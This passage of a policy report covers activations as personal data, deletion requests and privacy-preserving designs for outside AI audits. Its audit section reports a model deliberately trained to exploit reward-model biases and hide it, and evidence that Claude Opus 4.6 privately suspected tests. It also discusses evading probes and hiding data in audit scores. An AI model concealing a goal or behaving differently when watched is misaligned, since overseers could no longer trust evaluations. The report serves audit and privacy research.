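| Independent auditor without the weights | Often not | Probably not | Possibly anonymous |

The vendor's row follows from a rule that stops companies from avoiding the GDPR by outsourcing. If a vendor processes data on a developer's behalf, the EDPB judges the data from the developer's position. It judges the data from an auditor's position if the auditor decides independently what to do with it.

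Activations may still be personal data for an auditor who lacks the model's weights. The EDPB counts means of identification that a recipient could obtain through others, such as by hiring a specialist. The auditor might also be able to use a related public model or train a decoder. If the law lets the auditor demand the missing information, as it might if the auditor is a regulator, the EDPB treats that access as a means reasonably likely to be used.

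Data also becomes personal for both holder and recipient if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the person it relates to. Auditors normally report back to the developer. On a strict reading, an auditor who returns suspicious activations for an explanation would be handling personal data, because the developer can look up which user they came from.

Whether data is anonymous also depends on who could steal it. In another of the EDPB's examples, a media company gives a public authority data that can be linked to individuals only with records on the company's own servers. The data is anonymous for the authority, but not for hackers who could intercept it and also break into the poorly secured servers. The same could be true of activations that a developer gives to an auditor if the developer doesn't protect its model's weights.

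A contract that forbids the auditor to invert activations would help, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. The EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition, and says that contracts should only complement technical measures. Its approach to Google's search data seems more lenient. In *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, Rijo (2026) reports that the Board accepted contract-backed anonymisation for sharing this data with rival search engines, despite calling the click data highly unique. But in the letter, signed by its chair, Talus (2026), the Board warns that the measures might not be sufficient in other cases. The European Commission can impose and monitor the measures in Google's case, but it couldn't do this for an ordinary contract with an auditor.

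California gives contracts a larger role. Under its consumer privacy law, a business can treat data as deidentified if nobody could reasonably link it to a particular consumer and the business publicly commits not to reidentify it and binds recipients by contract. Since 2025, the law has also stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it, which contrasts with the Hamburg commissioner's view of weights. This provision doesn't mention activations, but it makes it harder to argue that vectors are exempt because of their format.

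### The case for a narrower rule

Treating every activation as personal data could discourage companies from protecting their users. If a developer had the same legal duties for one randomised yes-or-no flag as for a full log of hidden states, it would gain no legal advantage from sharing only the flag. *Context Is Not a Loophole* argues more generally that if regulators make anonymising data for a particular recipient too unattractive, companies will keep processing personal data under heavier and more opaque compliance structures. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

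Many activations also don't come from user conversations. Researchers often run public benchmark questions through a model, and the resulting vectors usually reveal nothing about anyone. An average over thousands of conversations may be just as harmless, though the EDPB warns that some techniques can extract information about individuals from aggregates.

These are good reasons to reject a blanket rule, but they barely support treating a file as anonymous if it contains one state per token from real conversations and its holder has the model's weights. The holder could recover the conversations from it, so calling the file anonymous would remove the users' legal protection without making them any harder to identify.

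If only some records in a dataset are anonymous and the holder doesn't separate them from the rest, the EDPB says the holder should treat the entire dataset as containing personal data. Few developers could check every conversation in a large log for clues to the user's identity. The guidelines also offer a simplified test that ignores differences between holders. This test can be stricter than the law requires, but it is easier to apply and may be more practical for a developer with a large log.

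### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data (Millendorf, *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*). The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the new wording, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It also wouldn't become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

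The second change would have mattered to outside auditors. If an auditor without the weights had sent activations back to the developer, they would not have become personal data in the auditor's hands because of what the developer knew.

The member states rejected the new definition of personal data and removed it from a draft in February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

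*EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that a September draft left the definition of personal data alone but restored part of the idea elsewhere in the text, by treating pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the position member states agreed on 21 October keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable.

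Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until the EU adopts a new law, the existing definition and the *EDPS v SRB* ruling apply.

### One deletion request

Suppose the user who asked about lithium tells the developer to delete the conversation. The GDPR normally gives the developer a month to respond. The developer can refuse to delete data it needs for certain purposes, such as meeting a legal obligation or defending a legal claim. Assume none of these exceptions applies.

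The text is simple to delete because the developer can find it through the user's account. The developer must also delete any copy that a monitoring system made after the text was flagged. The KV cache has probably expired already, since OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep theirs for a day at most, but the developer must delete any copy of the cache in longer-term storage.

A developer that deletes a user's text must also delete the logged activations if they carry an account or conversation number. If it kept one hidden state per token, it could still recover the deleted text.

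If the log has no such numbers, the developer may be unable to tell which activations belong to the user. The GDPR doesn't require the developer to collect extra information to find out, but users can supply it themselves. The user could provide the exact question, and the developer could run it through the model with the original instructions and look for matching activations. An attacker would use the same method to confirm a guess. A match would show that someone had typed the question, but not that this user had. For a short, common question, the developer would need other information, such as the time of the conversation.

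A probe score is personal data if it is linked to the user's account. A high score for mental-health content indicates something about the user's health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most information. The score may also affect how the company treats the user. The developer should delete the score along with the conversation, but it could keep a monthly total of flagged conversations if nobody could use the total to identify a person. The user can still ask the developer to correct errors in records it is entitled to keep, such as an activation verbalizer's false description of their nationality.

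The developer must also pass the deletion request to anyone who received the data, such as a probe vendor, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It therefore needs a record of who received which activations.

Tools trained on the activations are the hardest part of erasing a user's data. The test from Opinion 28/2024 is a sensible guide, although the EDPB wrote it for AI models trained on personal data, not probes specifically. By that test, the developer could probably keep a linear probe trained on a million conversations. If it trained the probe on only a few dozen, it should remove the user's example and retrain, which takes very little computing power. Retraining an activation verbalizer that learned to reproduce users' words takes far more. Developers can avoid this problem by training verbalizers on public text.

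## Giving outside auditors access to internal states

An outside auditor can learn things from a model's activations that its answers don't show. But if those activations come from real conversations, a developer that shares them could expose its users' data.

### What auditors gain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. It had been trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this. A language model acting as an automated auditor had to find the cause of its behavior. The auditor could succeed using only NLA descriptions and conversations with the model, without any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, it asked for something such as a recipe, got one that included chocolate for no good reason, and found NLA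 descriptions that identified this as a known reward-model bias.

This result comes from one deliberately altered model, and it depended on the layer. Descriptions from an NLA trained just before the model's midpoint named the general problem, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. If a developer shares activations from only one layer of its choosing, an auditor could therefore be unable to find the cause. An NLA also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so an auditor without the weights would need the developer's help to train one.

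Activations can also suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, in which case it may behave better than it does with real users. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, NLA descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

### An auditor who keeps a copy

Dong and colleagues describe a "curious-but-honest" auditor, who follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more from the data than the audit requires. This auditor runs the safety checks properly but secretly keeps the activations to invert later. The audit report would look the same whether or not the auditor kept them, so the developer might never find out.

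In this example, the auditor doesn't know the weights but knows which layer the activations come from and can run other texts through the model. An auditor has to run such texts anyway to train a detector, and could also use the resulting pairs of texts and activations to train a decoder that recovers users' prompts. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough to protect users from an auditor.

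Attackers could also steal activations from an auditor who would never try to recover user data from them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

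### What auditors can demand and what companies offer

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. The Act doesn't mention activations, but this wording seems broad enough to cover them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

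The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary. Developers that sign it promise to have independent evaluators test their most capable models unless, for example, they can't find anyone qualified. For monitoring after release, they promise evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both. That list doesn't include activations.

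Some companies already give evaluators more access than the public gets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

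The terms of access and publication vary widely, even among METR's recent reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, under older terms that gave the company a veto. Anthropic made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish less of what it saw. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to describe which of its conclusions depended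 on redacted material.

The non-public evidence changed what an outsider could conclude. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, which METR was able to read, Anthropic called an overall speed-up of more than two plausible.

Anthropic said it made the redactions for commercial reasons, because the information could speed up other AI developers. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report for the same reason. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Technical protections for users' data wouldn't have made this evidence easier to publish, because user privacy wasn't the obstacle. Such protections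 matter more for audits that use activations from real conversations.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published the new terms, but the point about authority still applies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't withdraw a supervisor's access. The Commission's powers under the AI Act are closer to those of a bank supervisor.

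### Which questions need real users' data

Many audits can avoid users' data altogether, and others need only a small part of it:

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Does the model have a hidden goal? | The auditor's own prompts |
| Do its activations reveal names or diagnoses? | Invented records |
| Does it behave differently when it suspects a test? | The auditor's own prompts and a sample of ordinary use |
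| How often does a monitor flag harmless users? | Real conversations, but only totals need to leave the developer |
| What went wrong in a particular incident? | The conversation in question |
| Did the developer delete activations on time? | Storage records, not the activations |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a baseline of ordinary use to check whether a detector for suspicion of testing flagged conversations in which nobody was testing the model. They used coding sessions from inside Anthropic, random conversations from users who had opted in to training, and conversations flagged as harmful. The detector flagged 2 of the 50 coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. An outside auditor could also start with staff sessions, though the developer's employees probably use the model differently from most customers.

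Opted-in conversations are more realistic, but a user who agreed to training may not expect an outside organisation to see the activations, so a developer would do better to ask about audits separately. The user also can't consent for a relative or colleague mentioned in the conversation. People who opt in may have less sensitive conversations than people who don't, which would make their conversations a poor sample for studying questions like the lithium one.

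More realistic test prompts can reduce the need for user data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

### What leaves the developer and what the auditor must trust

If an audit does need real conversations, the developer can limit what the auditor takes away. Most ways of doing this make the auditor rely more on the developer's honesty:

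| Design | What leaves the developer | What it protects | What the auditor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own prompts | Activations for those prompts | All users | That the developer supplied the model it actually deploys |
| Opted-in conversations | Activations or results for those conversations | Users who didn't opt in | That the sample is genuine and typical |
| Auditor's code on the developer's machines | Agreed results | Text, activations and weights | That the developer ran the code unaltered on complete data |
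| Secure hardware with attestation | Agreed results and proof of which code ran | Text, activations and weights | The chip's security, and that the input was complete |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted scores | Activations, and the auditor's method | That the developer used the real activations |
| Totals with differential privacy | Noisy totals | Each user's contribution | That the developer counted correctly |

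A developer can combine these designs. For example, an auditor's program could run on secure hardware and release only noisy totals.

Running the auditor's code on the developer's machines is the simplest way to study real activations without copying them. The auditor sends a program, the developer checks it and runs it on the logs, and only the results go back. METR's staff similarly work on Anthropic's equipment, which should make it harder for them to keep files than if Anthropic sent them copies. People on site may still see sensitive conversations on screen.

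Secure hardware gives the auditor evidence that the developer ran the right program. The process, called remote attestation, works roughly like this:

1. The auditor and developer agree on a program and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The chip loads the program into protected memory, computes the hash itself and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
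3. The auditor checks the signature and the hash before accepting the results.

This proves which program ran, but not that its input was genuine. The developer could leave out embarrassing conversations or load a better-behaved model. If the developer published a hash of each day's log before the auditor chose which days to examine, it couldn't later remove conversations without changing the hash. The program could also compute a hash of the model's weights, but the auditor would still need evidence that the public service uses the same weights.

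### How much a score can carry

Keeping activations on the developer's machines protects users only if the results are much less revealing than the activations. Suppose the auditor's program returns one 16-bit score for each token of a 1,000-token conversation. The scores can carry

16 × 1,000 = 16,000 bits

Encoding the conversation takes at most 17,000 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and only about 3,000 if ordinary text averages three bits per token. The scores therefore have enough capacity to hold the whole conversation.

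A dishonest auditor could deliberately use that room. The program could compress the text to 3,000 bits and hide three of them in the three lowest bits of each score. The other 13 bits would still hold the real result, so the scores would look normal.

Even a program written in good faith can leak text this way. If its scores were spread evenly over all 65,536 possible values, only about two of the 128,000 candidate tokens would match the score at each position. An auditor with the model's weights could test candidates from left to right, as in SIPIT, and use a language model to choose between the matches. Real probe scores tend to cluster, so more candidates would match, but a long series of scores could still greatly narrow down the possible texts.

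A yes-or-no flag for each conversation carries at most one bit, which can't reproduce a message. The flag can still be sensitive if it shows, for example, whether the user takes lithium, so the developer has to check what each program tests for as well as the size of its output.

The number of questions matters just as much, because a developer that allows unlimited one-bit programs lets an auditor recover the full text. An auditor could ask whether the third token is in the first half of the vocabulary, then halve the remaining candidates with each further question. Seventeen flags would identify the token, and 187 would recover all eleven tokens of the lithium question.

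### Adding noise to totals

For a question such as how often a monitor flags users, the auditor needs only a total. The developer can make the total differentially private by releasing

true total + Laplace noise of scale k/ε

where k is the largest number of conversations that any one user can contribute. Suppose a monitor flagged 500 of a million conversations, each from a different user, so k is 1. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the auditor still gets an almost exact answer. If one user could contribute up to 20 conversations, the standard deviation would be about 28, which is still small compared with 500.

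Randomising each flag separately works much less well for rare problems. At the same ε of 1, even after correcting for the wrong flags, the auditor's estimate of the total would have a standard deviation of about 960, nearly twice the true total. The advantage of randomised flags is that no one who receives them needs to see the true ones. A noisy total requires someone to count the true flags first, but the developer already has them and can do the count.

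An auditor can't tell from totals why the monitor flagged a particular person. An auditor investigating a single incident needs the conversation itself, ideally with the user's permission.

### SealCall

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without being able to read them. For example, it can multiply encrypted versions of 3 and 4 to get an encrypted 12, which only someone with the secret key can decrypt. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this to audits of AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails. The paper's system, SealCall, lets an outside provider check each action, or tool call, before the agent carries it out.

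In one example, a company's agent may read internal prices but must send a customer only the public ones. To judge whether an email is allowed, the auditor needs to know the user's instructions, the recipient, the content and where the content came from. Sending all of this in plain text would reveal the internal prices to the auditor, even if the auditor then blocked the email.

SealCall divides the work between three "domains":

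- The **agent execution domain** runs the agent and proposes the call.
- The **user control domain** prepares and encrypts the data, holds the secret key and decides whether the call can go ahead.
- The **audit service domain** receives encrypted data, calculates with it and returns encrypted results.

The user's side selects the relevant parts of the history and turns them into a sentence embedding, together with the task and the proposed call. It adds features such as the tool's name and the source of each argument, then converts everything into a single vector z. The auditor compares the encrypted z with encrypted vectors p₁, p₂ and so on, which represent known unsafe calls. The user's side decrypts the similarities and computes

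s = max (z · pⱼ), over all unsafe examples j

It blocks the call if s reaches a threshold. If the call changes after the check, SealCall requires a new audit.

The tests used 1,252 tool calls from two public benchmarks, 535 of them unsafe. SealCall identified unsafe calls with a mean F1 score of 0.840. Each score took an average of 0.176 seconds to compute under encryption. For all 760 records tested under encryption, the decision was the same as without it.

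The same tests show that simpler scoring would have worked better. The times in the table come from one selected model per method:

| Scoring method | Mean F1 | Safe calls wrongly blocked | Encrypted scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall's comparison with unsafe examples | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 s |
| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 s |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.3 s |

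Logistic regression was more accurate and about four times as fast. But SealCall's method lets the user see which unsafe example a call most resembled, and its responses take up less space.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from understanding the user's instructions. With a threshold meant to block at most 10% of safe calls, SealCall's F1 was 0.812, while a classifier that saw only the tool's name scored 0.846. Luo, Ma and colleagues also built 80 scenarios in which the call and the history stayed the same but the user's permission changed. Each scenario had two safe and two unsafe versions, and SealCall never classified all four correctly. This weakness is more serious than the F1 suggests, because the main purpose of such an audit is to decide whether the user authorised an action. The unencrypted methods also failed on every scenario, so encryption wasn't the cause.

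The encryption protects the content of users' data from a "semi-honest" auditor, who behaves like Dong and colleagues' curious-but-honest one, but a dishonest auditor could still return a false score. Preparing the data also raises the average time from 0.176 to 0.663 seconds, before any network delay. Without encryption, the user's own computer could do the scoring in about 19 millionths of a second. The provider might not want to hand over its unsafe examples for that, but with SealCall the user's side could already work them out by submitting specially chosen vectors.

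### Encrypting activations

SealCall encrypts text embeddings from a separate model, not the agent's own activations, so it can't show an auditor what the agent represents internally. Parts of the method could also work on activations. With the encryption settings from the speed test, one ciphertext can hold 4,096 numbers, the size of a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B. At the speed of SealCall's logistic regression, which used vectors of 1,150 numbers, a linear probe would take about 43 seconds to score a 1,000-token conversation, which is feasible for a sample of conversations. The support vector machine took 15 seconds per call, which suggests that more complex tools would be much slower. Encrypting an entire activation verbalizer is probably impractical for now.

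An audit of a developer would also need the auditor to hold the decryption key. In SealCall, the data owner decrypts the result, which suits a user who wants to know whether an action is safe but would let a developer misreport a bad score. The auditor could encrypt a probe with their own key and send it to the developer, who would apply it to the activations and return the encrypted scores.

This would hide the probe from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to avoid detection. But the developer also couldn't check what the probe measures. An auditor could reconstruct an entire hidden state of 4,096 numbers by sending 4,096 probes that each read one number. Even a single probe could test for a psychiatric condition instead of the agreed safety property. The developer could limit the number of probes, but it would need someone both sides trust to inspect them first and confirm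 what they measure.
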